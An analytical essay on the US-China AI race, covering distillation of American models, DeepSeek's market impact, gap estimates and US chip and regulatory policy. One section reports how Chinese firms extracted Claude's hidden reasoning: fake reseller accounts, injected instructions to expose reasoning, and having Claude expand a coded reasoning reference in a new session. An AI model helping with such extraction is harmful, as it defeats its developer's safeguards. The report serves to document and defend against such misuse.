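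It is unclear how much o1 helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek published its way of comparing attempts in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it didn't learn that from OpenAI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Arbel and Tokson note that V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek has said that it didn't train R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, though the web pages it used may have included text written by AI. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

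### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and others offer customers tools for it. A company that wanted to distil a rival's model could proceed as follows:

1. Collect many tasks that require a particular skill, such as fixing software.
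2. Send them to the rival's model, the teacher, and save its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. Discard bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. Train its own model, the student, to predict the saved text piece by piece.
5. Improve the student further with reinforcement learning.

Copying a better model is valuable because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. Imitation might raise a model's success rate on a hard problem from one in 1,000 attempts to one in ten, so it would need a hundredth as many attempts for each success. American developers have no better model to imitate, and they now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article cites a study in which DeepSeek trained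 a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other models, plays down the benefit in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He says that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, while the big gains come from reinforcement learning. Even if that is true, a good starting point can make reinforcement learning much cheaper. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the benefits very uneven. Distillation can greatly improve a skill for which a company has no training system of its own, but much of it is routine work such as cleaning up data.

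### Anthropic's accusations

In 2026 Anthropic published two accounts of Chinese companies using Claude in this way, although it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The February figures come from *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the September figures from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February |
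| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | February |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February |
| Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July | September |
| Moonshot | over 23 million, May to July | September |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million in 14 days | September |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million in 17 days | September |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | September |

The companies got access to Claude mostly through resellers, which opened thousands of accounts under false identities. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Claude's replies contain a coded reference to its hidden reasoning, which Moonshot and DeepSeek saved and then got Claude to turn back into the full text in a new session. They also passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and collected the replies, apparently without telling the customers.

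The February report also shows how quickly a release can help a follower. Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model.

Anthropic has an interest in making these campaigns look important, because it supports restrictions on selling chips to China and wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. The FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency have made similar accusations, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry says the charges have no basis in fact or law. The totals overstate how much the companies copied, because some exchanges served other purposes. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up data it had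 already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

### Closing the door

Anthropic announced stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company now controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage filter to block attempts to extract it, and bans, limits or charges persistent offenders. Anthropic says distillers now get 90–99% less of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The defences may cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk.

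These are the companies' own figures, and even a 99% cut might leave enough data to be useful. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would fall to about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in the DeepSeek study. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. ChinaTalk points out that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less well, because customers need to see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A rival can copy those actions and check the code.

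### Thirteen months or six and a half

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk. Without it, they would be expected to trail leading American developers by about 13 months. That figure is based on the Americans having about 16 times as much computing power and on how AI has improved with computing power in the past.

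A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so by this estimate each doubling is worth a little over three months. The formula used earlier for head starts, with computing power growing fourfold a year, would give a lead of two years, but it leaves out improvements in training methods. If those improvements roughly triple each chip's productivity every year, and the follower benefits from them too, the lead shrinks to roughly 13 months. Making up half of that lead would then help Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips.

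Another method gives a similar estimate of the lead. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing model halves every two to three months. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would therefore need 8 to 12 months to match one of its models. The estimate doesn't isolate the contribution of distillation, because followers' progress presumably includes the benefits of copying.

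The 6.5 months are more doubtful. The institute based that estimate on scarce evidence, such as the distillation experiments DeepSeek published with R1. In one experiment, a medium-sized model scored 47.0% on the AIME when trained with reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% when trained on R1's outputs instead. That is a large difference, but DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, and the model it trained was much smaller than R1. A company copying Claude sees less of the reasoning and wants a model nearly as good as the original.

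The estimate also seems to leave little room for other ways of catching up. Chinese models are about seven months behind, so distillation alone would explain almost all of the difference between that gap and the 13-month figure. But followers can also buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months later, hear about new methods or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months from American ones in total. However, it also thinks the American lead is two months longer than it appears, because American companies hold back their best models. If the true gap is nine months and the 13-month figure is right, all forms of copying together have saved only about four months.

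The new defences offer a partial test. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may reach nine months as the United States restricts both chips and distillation. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

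### People who change jobs

According to Epoch AI, methods spread partly through researchers changing employers and gossiping with each other. A new employee who brings no documents will still remember which experiments failed. People often move between leading companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. This figure doesn't measure how much knowledge moved with them.

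Competition leads AI companies to recruit each other's researchers, but it also gives employers a reason to stop them from leaving. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, but British courts can. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had paid some staff in Britain not to work for rivals for up to a year after leaving. Meta's hiring spree that summer moved researchers between companies, as described earlier, but if they brought what they knew about reasoning models, it also saved Meta some experiments.

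### How close the followers are

In *Our latest work*, a page from May 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which compared models on cybersecurity tasks, estimates that the leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

These figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this differs from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A follower that is six months behind but progresses at half the leader's speed needs a year. The measured gap can also shrink when the leader speeds up, because the leader then takes fewer months to build the same lead in ability.

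### Leaders and followers

The spread of knowledge clearly helps followers, who avoid dead ends, learn from better models and need fewer chips to match an existing ability. It also advances the frontier only if the leader learns from followers or a follower uses what it has learned to overtake the leader.

The transformer is the best example of a follower overtaking the leader, because OpenAI built on Google's design and didn't just copy it. Something similar may have happened with reasoning models. Anthropic followed OpenAI's o1 with a reasoning model of its own, and by 2026 the two companies were competing for the lead. When several companies are this close, what one learns from another can soon be used in the most advanced models.

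There is less evidence that knowledge flows back from Chinese followers to American leaders. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so OpenAI can't have learned how to build a reasoning model from R1. ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese advances in efficiency do reach American developers, but that American advances far outnumber them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western developer that drew on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi model to make its own model, Inkling, but that developer wasn't one of the leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have borrowed more than they admit, since they publish little about their methods.

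Copying can keep a follower behind. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly did this to avoid angering the White House and because he thinks distillation can help ByteDance keep closing the gap but makes it hard to pull ahead. If he is right, American efforts to prevent distillation will set Chinese developers back at first but may push them to do more original research, which would be more likely than copying to advance the frontier.

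## DeepSeek, and how a follower puts pressure on a leader

A rival that never takes the lead can still make the leader hurry. Suppose a company earns an extra $1 billion a month while nobody can match its best model, and its next model will be ready in eight months. If it thinks its closest rival needs a year to match the current model, it has no competitive reason to finish the next one early. If it then learns that its estimate was wrong and the rival needs only six months, it faces two months without a lead, and finishing two months early is worth $2 billion.

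News that rivals are catching up faster also makes the leader's next model less valuable. For example, the model might bring in an extra $12 billion if rivals take a year to match it, but only $6 billion if they take six months. If the model costs $8 billion to build, a leader that expects to be matched in six months would not build it. So a fast follower could speed up the leader or discourage it from investing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, investors feared that American companies would invest less.

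### What the $6 million left out

DeepSeek's claim to have built its model for under $6 million caused much of the alarm. The figure comes from its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covers only V3's official training. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as the report acknowledges, as well as salaries.

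R1 cost another $294,000 to train, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. By comparison, Altman said in 2023 that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*.

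By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on all its research computing in 2024 as on final training runs. If DeepSeek's ratio was similar, V3 and R1 took about $60 million of computing power. That would still be cheap, but ten times the figure that frightened investors.

### The crash and the response

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* (2025). Investors worried that developers would need fewer chips, but analysts at the financial firm Cantor thought advances in AI would make the industry want more computing power. If the price of a task falls by 90%, total spending rises only if customers buy more than ten times as many tasks.

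The big technology companies did not cut their spending plans. Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in the fiscal year to June, and Meta announced a budget of $60–65 billion on 24 January, three days before the crash. Both kept to those figures when they reported results on 29 January. In the first week of February, Google said it planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they had planned. But they had been increasing their spending before R1 appeared, so these figures don't show that DeepSeek made them spend more.

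OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, about when it had planned to before R1 came out. It had announced the model on 20 December, and on 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman had said that it would be ready in about two weeks. So the release doesn't show that R1 sped up OpenAI, although Altman had seemed to confirm this on 27 January, when he called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

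Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February, five weeks after R1, at the same price as the previous version. Five weeks is very little time to develop a new kind of model, so Anthropic had probably started well before R1 came out.

R1 may have had more influence on prices. OpenAI charged 63% less for o3-mini than for the older o1-mini, though R1 still cost only about half as much as o3-mini. OpenAI also let people use o3-mini for free, a plan Altman announced three days after R1's release. We don't know what OpenAI would have charged without DeepSeek, and small models were getting cheaper anyway. Free access uses chips that could have gone to research.

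The clearest change of plan concerned open-weight models. On 31 January Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness and needed a different strategy. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. It scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, almost the same as R1's 139.3. GPT-5, released two days later, scored 150. So R1's most visible effect on OpenAI's plans was the release of a model well behind the frontier.

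DeepSeek could also have sped up research by publishing the method behind R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. That is probably truer of universities than of OpenAI, which had already developed two generations of reasoning models.

### Surprise or position?

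DeepSeek released a preview of V4, a much stronger model, in April 2026, but markets hardly reacted. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, explained that R1 had shocked investors because nobody expected a Chinese model to compete at that level, whereas V4 continued a trend they already knew about (Liu, 2026, *China's AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model*).

This suggests that a surprise about a rival's position affects behaviour more than the position itself. But comparing R1 and V4 is a poor test of this, because V4 was probably further from the frontier than R1 was. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, while CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put V4 about eight months behind the frontier. Investors who cared only about that gap would also have been calmer about V4.

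The timing of the January crash is better evidence. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December and released R1 a week before the crash. Neither model changed over the weekend of 25 January, but DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Investors seem to have reacted when they noticed DeepSeek's competitive position, some time after it became public.

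The Beijing company Moonshot caused another surprise when it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 beat the best American models at one kind of coding, and an AI analyst predicted that it would "trigger some code red for some". Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

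A week after K3's release, government testers published less alarming results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never took full control of the program, but the best models did so for about 20 flaws. K3 ranked third in the world in Artificial Analysis' July index and had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to Sowetan's *As world debates AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026).

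Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so K3 can't have prompted them to start those models. A surprise can change share prices within a day and release plans within weeks, but a new model takes much longer. Any effect on the frontier would therefore appear only later, when many other things have changed too.

Surprises also affect political arguments. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded to R1 by praising the repeal of Joe Biden's order on AI safety. After K3, he said the United States couldn't risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

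### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as writing that V4 was about 3 to 6 months behind the best models.

CAISI's larger estimate for V4 depends partly on which tests it used. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers couldn't see. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software into another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

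CAISI combines these results into a single rating, on which GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

Small percentage gaps can be misleading. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. When the best models all score above 80, a gap of two or three points could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

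Other recent estimates, such as Ahmed's forecast of up to nine months, suggest that the gap is growing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks it may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models, according to Homeland Security Newswire. But in July the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cybersecurity was narrowing. A single release can change these estimates by months, so it's too early to be confident of either trend.

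All these comparisons probably understate the American lead if they date models by public release. The two months that ChinaTalk adds to correct for this also reflect how quickly Chinese companies tend to release new models. OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice of date can matter. OpenAI announced the model's results on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025, after further changes. A Chinese model that matched o3 in mid-October 2025 would have been six months behind its release and ten months behind its announcement.

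### Is China racing for the same goal?

China's published plans emphasize using AI. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A 2017 plan is more competitive and calls for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Neither sets a date for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some Chinese companies do aim to build it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's first priority.

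Journalists read these aims differently. Liu describes China's open-weight models as a way to compete by spreading AI quickly through industries such as e-commerce and robotics. Chow calls the strategy "fast following". Sowetan describes both countries as racing to develop more powerful models and reports that top Chinese leaders want faster development. It also reports that China's state security minister has warned of AI-generated political rumours and cyberattacks, so the leadership also sees reasons to control AI.

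Chinese companies' spending fits the adoption reading better. A month after R1's release, Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, a fifth of Google's capital spending in 2025. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

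But low spending doesn't prove low ambition, because American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips. Chinese chips are improving, and Huawei provided computing power for V4. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, however, the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, so developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training. A price war could also keep the Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, which counts more than 1,100 language models in the country.

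China may want to lead in general AI but be unable to, or it may care more about adoption. American companies and officials could feel the same race pressure either way, just as the belief in a missile gap sped up American missile building even though the Soviet Union wasn't racing.

### The argument that there is no race

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that the "AI race" with China is a mistaken idea because AI development, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. They write that a country could win a lasting victory only by using its lead to conquer its rival, force it into submission or destroy its ability to do AI research.

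They also argue that going faster helps the other side catch up, because AI knowledge leaks. They accept that some technologies leak slowly, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. A few countries have kept their leads in these for decades because they depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy. AI methods spread more easily, through papers, products and people who change jobs. ChinaTalk similarly argues that if American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from.

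Their economic argument is that AI companies can't easily lock in their customers. Few AI products have network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, and customers can switch to a cheaper or better model. This is a good reason to doubt that the first company to reach some milestone would dominate for long. But easy switching also increases the pressure to keep up, because a developer that falls behind loses customers sooner.

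Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can create one. In a security dilemma, one country takes a step to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Suppose each country spends $100 billion on AI for its own reasons, plus half of what it thinks the other spends. Each spends $200 billion if both estimate correctly, but $250 billion if each overestimates the other's spending by 20%. Each can then cite the other's budget as proof that it was right to worry.

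They think racing is unwise and its rewards are small, but also that the idea of a race leads countries to invest more and companies to test less. Those effects support the claim that rivalry brings AI sooner, though they don't estimate how much faster AI advances as a result.

The strongest reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI could soon do much of the work of improving AI. A country with a small lead might then pull so far ahead that its rival could never catch up. They answer that research usually has diminishing returns, that chips and electricity will limit progress, and that the rival will start to catch up once its own AI begins to improve itself.

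Their answer is right about the time between leader and follower, but it leaves out the gap in ability. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its AI starts to improve itself, and its AI research ability takes four months to double the first time. If every later doubling also takes four months, the leader's ability is 3.4 times the follower's when the follower starts. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, it is 8 times the follower's, and if each takes twice as long, 2.6 times. If the follower then goes through the same stages at the same speed, it reaches every level seven months after the leader in all three cases. So self-improvement doesn't lengthen the lead by itself, but it could give the leader a much larger advantage during those seven months.

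Chinese developers might progress more slowly than American ones, because they have about a sixteenth of the computing power. If chips limit AI self-improvement, as Arbel and Tokson expect, the American lead could grow. They think China's electricity supply could offset this. In 2024 China added generating capacity equal to about a third of the American grid's, several times what the United States added, though Arbel and Tokson write that it added more than the entire grid has. The extra electricity would help China only if it could also get enough chips to use it.

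## How the race with China entered US federal policy

American presidents of both parties have treated AI as a contest with China, but they have disagreed about chip exports. Joe Biden restricted chip sales to China to keep the United States' technical lead, while Donald Trump allowed some of those sales to protect American companies' market share.

The idea of an AI race with China is older than ChatGPT. In 2018 Congress set up a commission on AI and national security, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission warned in its final report in March 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within ten years.

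### Restrictions and reporting under Biden

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China the most powerful AI chips, roughly Nvidia's A100 and better, and the equipment to make them. It would normally refuse licences for most Chinese buyers. Officials said that China was using supercomputers to modernise its armed forces and watch its citizens, and that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

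Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the original. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. Commerce stopped H800 sales in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, was mainly about safety and did not mention China by name. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and what their safety tests had found. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that amount of computing. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, even one above the threshold.

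China mattered more in Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024, which warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if it adopted AI too slowly. Biden told agencies to adopt AI faster for national security, make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas, and help data centres get permits and power. The memorandum also directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models before release, if the developers agreed.

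In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip export licensing to most of the world and restricted exports of the most advanced models' parameters. By the end of his term, Biden was asking developers for more information, helping them build faster and trying to hold China back.

### Trump's first months

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan and told agencies to undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered the new policy. The new order put no duties on companies and, like Biden's, it did not mention China.

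Vice President JD Vance delivered this message at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, criticised European technology rules, and warned other governments about subsidised technology from authoritarian regimes, plainly meaning China. He also suggested that large companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The speech had no legal force. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed.

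In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration wrote that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan recommended more than 90 federal actions, including faster permits for data centres, exports of complete American AI systems to allies, tighter control of chips that might reach China, and tests of Chinese models for censorship. It also advised agencies to consider a US state's AI rules before giving that state AI-related funding. These were mostly instructions to the government, and few of them changed what developers had to do. Later that year Trump added the Genesis Mission, a federal project to build AI for science with the Energy Department's data and supercomputers.

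### Trying to block state laws

Congress has never passed a general AI law, so states have written most of the rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, Ted Cruz, had just held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". But on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

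Republicans tried again in November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), but failed again. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It set up a Justice Department team solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists later steps, which, like the order, are not statutes. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

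White House pressure probably stopped at least one state bill. A Republican legislator in Utah proposed requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader, also a Republican, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

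Other states continued to regulate AI. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the technology industry had asked him to veto it, and by June states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That month two House members, one from each party, proposed freezing state AI laws for three years instead of ten, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower, and its Democratic co-author is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

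### Selling chips to China, then stopping

Policy on chip exports changed more sharply. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. In July it allowed them again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. In December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the revenue.

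*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies as they turned to domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, permission to sell would not have preserved Nvidia's market share for long either.

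Chinese developers could also rent American chips in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore rose as demand in China fell. In mid-November 2026 Commerce restricted these rentals too, requiring exporters to get a licence if a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. By Commerce's measure of performance, the limit is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, little more than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3.

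BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. It also doubts that the bureau has the legal power for every part of the rule, because the bureau had earlier asked Congress for such a power. The rule also formally ended Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its planned controls on exporting model parameters.

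Congress may now take the decision on chip sales to China away from the president. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both parties have agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, though Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The others would require location tracking for chips and press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

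Both sides of this dispute talk about winning. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that America "must win the global AI competition" and would be best served if the world's AI ran on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also told House investigators that a ban would give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market, which The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* considers the best argument against the restrictions.

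### Talks with Beijing

The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI risks. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September 2026, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The White House then announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump still said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

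Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. That day Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or dates. This was a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win.

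Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI. The two governments have also agreed in principle to explore a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, although its scope is unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In its official account of the meeting, China called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention chips. Neither side has proposed a limit on how fast its companies may develop AI, and Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. The talks could still slow the race indirectly if they made each government less afraid of the other, but American officials tightened the chip rules in the same week.

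### How much of this was about China?

Looking at which policies outlasted the change of president is one way to separate the influence of the race from that of party politics. Restrictions on the best chips continued, with interruptions, as did help for data centres. Both make sense if a government wants to stay ahead of China. The reporting duties ended on the day the other party took over, after less than 15 months.

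In December 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors, Trump had promised to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Republicans repeated the promise in their 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", in a passage that doesn't mention China. The race gave Republicans a good argument for the repeal, but they would very probably have repealed the order without it.

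Lobbying and bargaining explain more of the reversals on chips than rivalry with China does. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, though China was no less of a rival by then. Lutnick linked the July decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. Lau and colleagues report that Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision. Nvidia also helped defeat a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on its chips. The bill's sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, accuses the company of spending $5 million to defeat it.

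The swing back towards restrictions also had an accidental cause. In November 2026, Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He resigned, then returned 11 days later after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate him. Congress had been working on the chip bills for months, but they lacked momentum until the scandal.

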